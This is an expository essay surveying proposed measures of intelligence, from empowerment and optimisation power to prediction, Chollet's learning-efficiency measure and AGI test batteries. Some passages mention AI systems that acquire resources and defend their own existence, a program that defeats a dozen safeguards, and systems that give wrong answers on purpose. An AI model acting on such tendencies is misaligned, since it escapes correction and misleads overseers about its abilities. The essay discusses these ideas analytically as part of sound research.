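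*Active Inference* (2026) describes a further conflict between empowerment and having a goal. Once a system selects its actions to meet an objective, it has fewer ways to act, and its empowerment shrinks. The paper also separates objective empowerment, the control a system could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Someone who wrongly believes a door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment. A tester who asks whether a system seeks control would have to choose between the two measures. The objective measure penalises the system for its ignorance, while the subjective one requires the tester to attribute beliefs to it.

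Some of the tester's other choices have nothing to do with agency but can change the result completely. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a system and its environment, relative to a time horizon and a convention about which readings count as different. Suppose a text predictor chooses from 50,000 words and reads back each word it writes. Over one word, its empowerment is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, whether or not it has been trained. If the tester counts only changes outside the text, and nobody acts on what the predictor writes, its empowerment is 0.

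### Causal entropic forces

In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) build the preference for open options into the physics of a simulation. They calculate the entropy of all the paths an object might take from its present state over a fixed period, which roughly measures how varied those paths are. They then apply a force that pushes the object towards states with higher path entropy.

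In one simulation, a particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In another, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it there, a position from which the pole could easily move to any other. In a third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared this to an animal using a tool, and suggested that the forces driving these simulations might be the basis of a general model of adaptive behaviour.

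Marcus and Davis (2013) attacked the work in a *New Yorker* article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*. They noted that the publicity stressed that nobody had given the simulations a goal, but replied that the right behaviour appears only if somebody sets up the simulation suitably. An ape offered a grape and a cucumber takes the grape at once instead of waiting to keep its options open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, which does not make them unintelligent. To fit such cases, a defender would have to redefine "option" each time. This is a serious problem for a measure of intelligence, because the tester could make almost any behaviour look good by deciding what counts as an option after seeing the behaviour.

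Marcus and Davis also called the physics make-believe, since real gas particles do not gather in the middle of a box. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) disagreed in *Stuck in the middle again*, defending the paper as a legitimate "what if" exercise of a kind common in physics, though he found a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company excessive.

Kappen (2013) raised an objection in *Comment*. If time is divided into small steps, path entropy is the sum of the randomness that noise adds at each step. When the noise is equally strong everywhere, this sum is the same from every starting point, so no direction increases it and the force is zero. Kappen argued that the simulations used noise of this kind and that bouncing off the walls would not change the result, so the published theory could not explain the particle or the balanced pole. He allowed that the tool puzzle might be different,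 because an observer there may not see every relevant variable.

Even if the simulations work as described, the disc does not work anything out, because only the equation for the force takes possible futures into account, and the force acts on the disc from outside. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. In that case, the quality of the model and the sampling would be better evidence of intelligence than the force itself.

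*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that does not involve counting options. It divides the useful physical work a system extracts from its environment by the amount of information the system irreversibly processes to do so. This requires no goal and no assumption about how the system makes decisions. But a system could extract a lot of such work without doing anything a given task requires, so the paper adds a second, task-specific measure that counts only the part of the effect aligned with a goal.

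### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target a system hits. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way of measuring how many there are:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one reached)

A system that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes has an optimisation power of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. One that reaches an outcome in the top half has at least 1 bit.

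The result depends entirely on the ranking. Suppose a system can turn each of ten switches on or off, which gives 1,024 combinations. The table shows its score if the tester prefers more switches on, and if the tester prefers more switches off.

| Switches on at the end | Bits if "on" is better | Bits if "off" is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

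The score also depends on how outcomes are counted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, includes in its general set-up a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. If each switch springs back on by itself 90% of the time, all ten will be on in about 35% of cases without any help, so a system that gets them all on scores only 1.5 bits.

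Yudkowsky means the ranking to be the system's own preferences. If the tester infers those preferences from the final position of the switches, every combination scores 10 bits, because some ranking puts it first. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the preferences, some to infer how powerful the system is, and the rest to check the predictions that follow. As with Dennett's lectern, attributing preferences to the system has to improve the predictions. Dividing the evidence avoids circularity, as it did with the thermostat, but the tester still cannot decide between goals that fit equally well.

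The tester could instead supply the ranking as a scoring standard, but this brings back a particular goal and the complaint about staples. Averaging over every possible ranking would not help, because each combination of switches comes first in as many rankings as any other, so every combination would get the same average.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds efficiency and breadth to the number of bits. A commenter on his essay objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Another compared a climber on a single smooth hill with one who has to find the highest of many peaks. If the same fraction of each landscape lies at least as high as its climber's final position, both climbers get the same score, although the second had the harder search. The wealth objection also applies to Taylor's definition, since a rich person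 may hold more resources than a more intelligent poor person. A tester could reduce the problem by starting every system with the same resources and scoring only what it gained.

### Goals that call for few resources

Some goals give a system little reason to gather resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goal can take over. Taylor gives the example of an agent that wants to die as quickly as possible, which would fail to achieve most convergent instrumental goals. She accepts that it would count as unintelligent. She thinks very impatient agents would also tend to score low, because they would not stop to build up energy first.

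This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's argument about staples. Suppose an engineer gives a program the goal of shutting itself down, and a dozen safeguards are in place to prevent it. The program studies the safeguards, finds a flaw in each and shuts itself down within a minute. It gained some knowledge along the way but ended with no energy or money. If a paperclip maximiser is not stupid for making few staples, then by the same reasoning this program is not stupid for ending up without those resources. A defender of the measure could count the knowledge and ignore the lack of energy and money, but would then need to know the program's goal to decide which resources mattered.

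The definition can also favour a goal by accident. Taylor imagines agents that firmly believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in various ways. One of them happens to like an arrangement that, unknown to it, is a working quantum computer. It could achieve far more than the other agents by building many of these, even though its judgement is no better than theirs. Taylor concludes that goals which do not affect intelligence at all may be difficult to identify.

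In the discussion of Taylor's proposal, one reader suggested a definition that favours none of these goals: an intelligent system can set itself arbitrary goals, and its intelligence depends on how wide a range of them it can reach. Taylor thought this came close, but asked whether a paperclip maximiser could steer towards a world with few paperclips, since it has the skill to do so but would never use it. She suggested treating the goal as a separate module from the rest of the agent, which could then steer towards many different states. The reader answered that a goal counts as reachable if reinforcement learning could train the system to achieve it. A tester could try this on a program whose goal is easy to replace, but with a brain, or a system whose goal has no identifiable location, training might change the abilities along with the goal.

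Another reader thought of capability as the number of bits of the environment that an agent controls. Two agents may control the same number of bits but different ones, as when a beaver controls the level of a stream and a locksmith controls doors. The areas that agents control overlap much only when the agents control a great deal. If so, a measure based on shared instrumental goals would work best for extremely powerful systems and be least reliable for existing ones.

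### Options matter to a system that chooses between them

Suppose four rooms each contain something whose value to a robot is a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot can enter only one particular room, it gets 0.5 on average. If it can see what is in all four and enter the best, it gets 0.8. This holds whatever the robot values, which is why having options is useful for almost any goal. But a robot that picks a room at random still gets 0.5 on average, so the extra options are worth something only if the robot uses them to get what it values.

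Taylor's definition rests on the same assumption. Convergent instrumental goals are those that effective utility maximisers would pursue. Such an agent assigns a value to every outcome and acts to maximise the expected value, and Taylor concedes that the definition may depend on this picture of agency. A tester can measure the energy that any system collects, but the reason for treating it as a sign of intelligence is that the system is assumed to need energy for something, and a system that only answers questions may need none.

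One reader objected that Taylor's proposal describes a measure, not a definition. The reader argued that Omohundro's drives concern games with many turns, where gains in one turn help in the next, whereas a system can show intelligence in a game with only one turn. Taylor replied that longer games better fit "intelligent agency", which she had set out to define. She said one could score accuracy on single questions, although a system that gave wrong answers on purpose would then look unintelligent.

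Her reply narrows the claim considerably. A tester who scores resources or control doesn't have to specify a system's goal, but still assumes that the system has one and that achieving it takes more than giving a correct answer.

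## Measures based on prediction and learning

A system that only answers questions may have no use for energy or money, but a tester can still ask it to make predictions. The system gives a probability for each possible outcome, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The tester doesn't have to decide whether the system is trying to do anything.

### Log loss

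The standard score is *log loss*. If the system gave a probability of p to the outcome that occurred, its loss in bits is

loss = −log₂ p

A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.8 loses 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 loses 1 bit either way. In a town where it rains on 80% of days, a system that exaggerates by always forecasting 0.9 loses 0.79 bits a day on average, compared with 0.72 for one that always forecasts 0.8.

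To measure breadth, the tester varies the source of the data, using, for example, the weather, the next word of a novel, or a patient's blood pressure. The tester then averages over the sources, as Dhar and colleagues average over tasks. The raw losses are not comparable, because no system can average below 1 bit per toss of a fair coin, whereas the loss for predicting whether the sun will rise can be close to zero. A fairer score is how many fewer bits a system loses than a simple rule, such as always forecasting each outcome at its usual frequency.

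Somebody still has to choose the sources and their weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a view on which no such average makes sense, because each kind of intelligence belongs to its own setting. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked, which works on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. Anyone who holds this view will object to every measure of general intelligence, whether or not it mentions goals.

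The tester also has to list the possible outcomes in advance. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* points out that this fails in open environments, where the possible outcomes change over time.

### Prediction and compression

Anyone who can predict a file well can also store it in less space. For example, if a source produces four letters with the probabilities in the table, the code saves space by giving common letters shorter labels than rare ones.

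| Letter | Probability | Code | Log loss of a predictor that knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

Without the probabilities, a thousand letters would take 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits. This code averages 1.75 bits per letter, or about 1,750 bits in total. Each label's length in bits equals the predictor's log loss on that letter. Arithmetic coding achieves almost the same result when the probabilities are not powers of one half, so a system's total log loss on a file is within a few bits of the size to which its predictions could compress the file.

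*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reports an argument that any test meant for every kind of subject should be based on two-part compression, in which one part states a rule and the other records whatever the rule doesn't explain. For a year of tide heights, the rule might be a short formula based on the moon and sun, and the second part would contain small corrections for storms. A system that finds the formula needs far less space than one that stores the heights one by one.

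### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It assigns a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to each program whose output begins with the data seen so far, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then predicts each possible next symbol in proportion to the total weight of the programs that would print it next. Legg and Veness list this work among the sources of the universal intelligence measure.

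Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. A 20-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 five times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives the next 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

If a program of K bits can describe the true source, this method's total loss is guaranteed to be at most about K bits more than that of a predictor that knew the source from the start. For a source with a 500-bit description, the excess is at most about 500 bits over a million symbols, or 0.0005 bits per symbol. Program length again depends on the choice of reference machine, but changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss, which matters less as the data accumulate. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the same change can reorder the whole ranking.

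No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because there is no general way to find out what every program will eventually print. A perfect score would require its predictions, which real systems can only approximate.

### Definitions of intelligence as prediction

In *P*, Gamez (2025) proposes a universal measure of intelligence based on the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment and adjusts for the complexity of both the predictions and the environment. Gamez tried it on an agent in a virtual maze and another that predicted time series, and hopes the measure will eventually place humans, animals and machines on a single scale.

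Gamez's *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) sets out an earlier version and explains why he decided against using goals and rewards. A computer processes a variable named "reward" no differently from one named "punishment". Goal-based scores also mix up planning with physical strength. If two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres but only one is strong enough to do it, only that one gets the reward, though they understand the problem equally well.

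In this earlier version, each agent predicts its own future internal states, including what its senses will register, because it would be unfair to judge a dog on colours it can't see or a person on smells that only a dog can detect. The score in one environment is

(K/L) × sum of (1 − H)

H is the Hellinger distance between the predicted and actual probability distributions. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. L is the length of the predictions and K is their length after compression, so easily compressed predictions count for less. Gamez calls the total over all environments crystallised intelligence, and calls its rate of increase fluid intelligence. Oddly, an agent with nothing left to learn about its maze therefore has no fluid intelligence there, however quickly it learned.

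Gamez acknowledges a more serious problem, which is that a system could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step and predict them all perfectly. Each counter adds little to the score, but there could be a great many. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment. An observer also has to decide which parts of a system count as predictions, which is easy for a program that prints probabilities and hard for a brain.

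*On the universal definition of intelligence* discusses Gamez's claim that, for current AI systems, predictive ability is the same as the ability to achieve goals. The paper accepts this for a system built for a single purpose. For example, a program that identifies faces achieves its purpose exactly as often as it predicts the right name. But the paper expresses doubt that the claim holds for a system that has several goals or creates new goals for itself, and leaves the question open.

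The doubt is reasonable, because the same prediction can call for different actions depending on the goal. In the paper's example, two people both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. A purely predictive definition rates them as equally intelligent. The paper treats this as a weakness, so its own definition also requires that an intelligent subject be able to gain something from its accurate predictions.

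This addition reintroduces agency, because the paper requires an intelligent subject to be motivated to gain benefits. The paper concludes that today's commercial AI systems do not qualify. But the person without the umbrella may not mind getting wet. If instead they don't know that an umbrella would keep them dry, a tester can find this out by asking for another prediction, of how wet they would get with and without one.

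The paper's proposed test doesn't need the motive either. A laundry robot would predict the best times to hang out the washing and bring it in, and the tester would then weigh the clothes to measure how wet they are. Dry clothes benefit their owner, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the robot benefits too.

### Is low log loss a goal?

Log loss measures how accurately a system predicts without assuming that accuracy is the system's goal, so a prediction test does not have to assume an agent. A printed tide table predicts high water to within minutes, and a tester could compare it with another table over a year without assuming that either has goals. A text predictor can be tested in the same way, whether or not it has goals.

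A high loss can still be misleading. In the rainy town, a forecaster who deliberately gives rain a probability of 0.2 every day loses 1.92 bits a day, nearly twice as much as one who always says 0.5. Swapping the probabilities of rain and no rain would reduce the loss to 0.72 bits, so the forecasts contain as much information as honest ones. As with the learner that avoids reward, the tester can detect this only by looking for a pattern in the errors.

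A low loss is better evidence if the system has not already seen the answers and cannot influence them. A text predictor may have memorised the novel it is tested on. An influential analyst who predicts a run on a bank may cause one by publishing the prediction. Testers can avoid both problems by using new data and keeping the predictions secret until the outcome is known.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

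A low loss on familiar kinds of data doesn't show how a system came to predict them well. The system may have learned from a few examples or from billions, or its designers may have built the answers in. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system gains new skills.

Chollet's framework measures a system that writes programs. During training, the system receives examples of a task, produces a program for it, and updates itself using feedback. The tester then freezes the last program and runs it on new examples. Chollet attributes skill to the frozen program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

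The new examples have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails when the tester presents −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed.

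Chollet calls this feature of a task *generalisation difficulty* (GD). It measures what fraction of the shortest program that does well enough in the final test one would still have to write if one already had the shortest program that does perfectly in training. GD is 0 if the training program already does well enough in the test. The version Chollet uses to judge a particular system also lets one draw on everything the system contained at the start.

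The full formula then has roughly this structure:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × average over courses of training of GD / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value the tester places on reaching the required level of skill, P is the share of the solution that the system already contained, and E is the amount of relevant information it gained from its training. Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task where GD is 0.6 and P is 0.1 for both. If the first needed an E of 0.2 and the second needed 0.5, the first gets 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second gets 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. A system whose engineers had installed a finished chess program would score 0 for playing chess, because its GD would be 0.

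The tester has to choose the tasks, the scoring rule, the required skill level and the value of each task. Chollet calls these values a subjective frame of reference, and says that someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. The tester also needs to know what the system contained at the start, which is hard to find out if its maker keeps the training data secret. None of the program lengths can be calculated exactly. In practice, researchers use sets of tasks such as Chollet's ARC puzzles, which later became interactive.

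Chollet's measure does not require the tester to assume that the system has a goal of its own. Chollet writes that the system's "goal" is implicitly to produce skilled programs, but he puts the word in quotation marks and does not explain why the system should pursue it. A tester can score any procedure that turns examples and feedback into programs. The feedback can include the correct answers as well as a number, so unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's does not depend on whether the system treats a number as something to increase. A system that ignores all feedback will still score badly, and the score won't show whether it was unable to learn or disposed not to.

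*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to that alone. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) leaves learning out of the definition altogether. A system is intelligent with respect to a concept if, given some examples of it, the system can produce others that a chosen set of judges cannot tell apart from the originals. A language model with fixed parameters would still qualify wherever it gives consistently correct answers.

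Ng's definition doesn't require a goal or reward, but it is very permissive, since a species producing offspring also qualifies as an expression of intelligence. It measures what a system can do now, whereas Chollet's formula measures how efficiently the system acquired that ability. Someone hiring a translator needs to know the candidate's current ability, but learning efficiency matters more for a job that will keep changing.

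### From prediction to action: AIXI

A tester can turn any prediction test into a test of goal achievement. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes how to do this with sequences, by treating the system's guess at the next symbol as its action and giving it a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not.

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, makes the conversion in the other direction by using a version of Solomonoff's predictor that takes account of actions. At each step it considers every program that could be simulating its environment, given the history so far, again giving shorter programs more weight. It then calculates the expected total reward of each possible plan, takes the first action of the best one, observes the result and repeats the process.

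The planning can be very simple when there is only one choice to make. Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that the left-hand door hides £10 and a 40% chance that the right-hand door hides £20. The expected winnings are £7 and £8, so a planner whose goal is to maximise winnings opens the right-hand door. A planner whose goal is to minimise them opens the left-hand door using the same predictions, so the goal affects only the planning.

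In practice, planning may be the hard part. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly how any legal move will change the board and still lose every game. The tester could include harder questions, such as who will win from a given position if both sides play perfectly. Answering these well requires much of the same calculation as playing well. So a prediction test can cover planning, but only if the tester chooses questions that require it.

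### From action to prediction: the theorem of Richens and colleagues

If a system reliably achieves many goals, it must contain a good deal of predictive knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. Researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. Their theorem has these conditions:

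- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment, and it never chooses at random.
- The agent accepts goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

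An observer can then work out a world model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a P of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then succeed at most r times in ten attempts, or press a green button and then succeed more than r times. When r is 6, the chance of at most six successes is only 35%, so a perfectly competent robot presses green. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red. From this switch at r = 7, the observer can infer a success rate of about 70% without watching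 the robot grip anything.

The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. If one switch lights a lamp 90% of the time and another 20%, such an agent only has to know which switch is better. It would behave the same way if the figures were 60% and 50%, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the actual probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any part of the world model from the behaviour of an agent that is perfect only at such one-step goals.

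They also ran experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last condition. The world models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The goals must still refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the best policy in this proof acts almost entirely at random after its first choice. This works because there is no time limit, and the result might not hold if speed mattered.

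"Agent" in both papers means a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. The tester supplies all the goals, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent has any of its own. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. So a system that does well on a broad enough range of the tester's goals must have the knowledge that a prediction test measures, though a system may predict well without being able to plan.

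### Knowledge that comes only from acting

Suppose a box has a lamp and eight switches, one of which controls the lamp. A tester gives a system records in which the switches are always all on or all off. The system can soon predict the lamp perfectly, but no number of these records will reveal which switch controls it. If the system could flip the switches itself, it could find out in three tries by turning on only half of the remaining candidates each time.

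A passive prediction test may therefore miss causal knowledge, because two systems with different ideas about which switch works would have the same loss. The tester can add records of experiments in which somebody moved the switches separately. This would show whether the system can learn from other people's experiments, but not whether it would have thought of doing them. Richens and colleagues also expect that a system will have to learn some of what it needs while it acts if nobody can build an accurate model in advance.

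A tester who wants to measure exploration can let the system choose three switch settings, show it the results and then score its predictions for all 256 settings. Chollet's framework allows this, because the course of training can depend on what the system does. The system has to act in such a test, and if it chooses its settings badly, it will usually predict badly. The score is still a log loss, and a simple search program that halves the candidates each time would get a perfect score without needing any desire to learn how the lamp works.

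## Batteries of cognitive tasks compared with human performance

Psychologists usually test people's intelligence with many kinds of short tasks, such as defining words, continuing number series and repeating lists of digits, and mark the answers right or wrong. They need a standard for scoring each task, but they don't have to work out the subject's own goals. The claim that such tests measure something general rests on the finding that, in large groups, people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others.

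### The g factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. The table gives an invented example with four tasks. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tasks rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that neither score helps predict the other.

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mental rotation | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
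| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman's explanation was that all the tasks draw on a single factor, which he called *g*, for "general". Each task has a loading, which is the correlation between its scores and g. If the tasks have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Here, loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduce the whole table. The figure for vocabulary and number series, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A researcher who has only the correlations can work backwards to the loading for vocabulary:

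(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64 = 0.8²

Real results fit less neatly because similar tasks share something extra, so psychologists add narrower factors. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which many modern intelligence tests follow, has three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes them as g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

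A factor that fits the table need not correspond to anything in people's heads. Godfrey Thomson, a longtime critic of Spearman, pointed out that many small abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each task draws on a random 50 of them. Two tasks will share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though no single ability is common to all the tasks. Oldenburg and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or a useful statistical artefact.

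Either way, g describes differences between people. Correlations between test scores can be calculated only across a group, so a psychologist needs a group's results to estimate one person's g.

### Boring's remark

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test". This definition is open to its own charge of circularity. If intelligence is by definition whatever the tests measure, the tests can't be wrong, and a football quiz would be as good an intelligence test as any other.

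Anyone can give the quiz and add up the marks without knowing the result in advance, so the circle is not vicious. But calling the result "intelligence" would add nothing to the score. Boring meant his definition as a starting point, until research allowed a better one. Correlations already improve on it, since a psychologist could drop the football quiz if its scores correlated only weakly with those on the other tasks. But a whole battery could still share the same fault, so psychologists also check whether scores predict anything outside the tests, such as marks at school, as part of assessing construct validity.

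### Human tests with machines as subjects

An examiner who tests people explains each task, gives an example and assumes that the person understands and tries. That assumption can fail with a machine, as it does with the text predictor that answers an exam question with more questions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or "under what conditions of access and effort".

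The tester only has to assume that the instructions cause the system to produce the best answers it can. This is weaker than assuming that the system tries, which sounds like an assumption of agency. Typing "Model answers" at the top of the page may be enough for a text predictor, whether or not it tries to do anything. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for whatever a tester does to get a system to show an ability it has. Standard instructions usually work for people, but with a machine the tester may have to experiment and can never be sure that a better prompt doesn't exist.

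A task that isolates one ability in people may also fail to isolate it in machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test about completing patterns of shapes, measures reasoning in people because nearly all of them can see the shapes clearly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best language models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of images. Their scores on the images therefore depended heavily on how well they could perceive the shapes.

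Correlations found among people need not hold among machines. Suppose three language models score 40, 60 and 80 on a vocabulary test, and each gets the same score on an arithmetic test as it did on vocabulary. The correlation between the tests is 1. If the tester adds a pocket calculator, which scores 0 on vocabulary and 100 on arithmetic, the correlation falls to −0.38. A random sample of people contains no one like the calculator, but engineers can build a machine with almost any combination of strengths, and there is no agreed population of machines to sample from.

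*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, who found that the abilities of a variety of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. This could produce a common factor that doesn't much resemble human g. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, models with more training may be better at most things, and a factor extracted from their scores may mainly reflect how much training each one had.

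### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless take their list of abilities from research on people. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They adapt CHC theory into ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points, so 100% means AGI. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

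| Ability | Examples of what the tasks require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors, understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
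| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on humans and added up the scores, so "general" here means that the tasks cover most of the list. This total is not an estimate of g, because they did not look for a common factor in the models' scores and could not have found one with only two models.

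The weights are also a choice, as they acknowledge. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as reaction time to a single stimulus. Their example of planning is to fit a 14-day trip to three European cities around the available flights. The question states the goal, so a system can earn the point without having any goals of its own. No task asks the system to set a goal. The closest is a small part of long-term memory, in which the system must keep applying a user's preferences without a reminder.

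They also distinguish AGI from what they call "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Either could come first. A system with no tendency to acquire resources or protect itself could still score 100%, although Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to do both.

The zero for memory storage has attracted more criticism than the low weight on planning. Under equal weighting, a system that cannot retain anything new can score as much as 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system can count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with a range of averages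 that increasingly penalise weak areas, which lowers GPT-5's score from over 50% to about 24% for the same answers.

Much stronger models have appeared since, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests researchers have proposed. It found strong results on several, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but noted that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the other proposed dimensions. In October 2025, Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on that paper's battery by the end of 2028,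 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, proposes a different list, with ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list excludes speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though the paper recommends measuring it separately.

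Testers first give the system many tasks for each cognitive faculty, using unpublished questions. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty and present the results as a profile.

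A system that can search the internet may answer history questions without remembering any history, so Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools.

A profile avoids weighing one faculty against another, although the tester still has to combine the task scores within each faculty. But it can exaggerate small differences. If nearly everyone scores between 97 and 100 on recognising everyday objects, a system that scores 96 will rank below nearly everyone.

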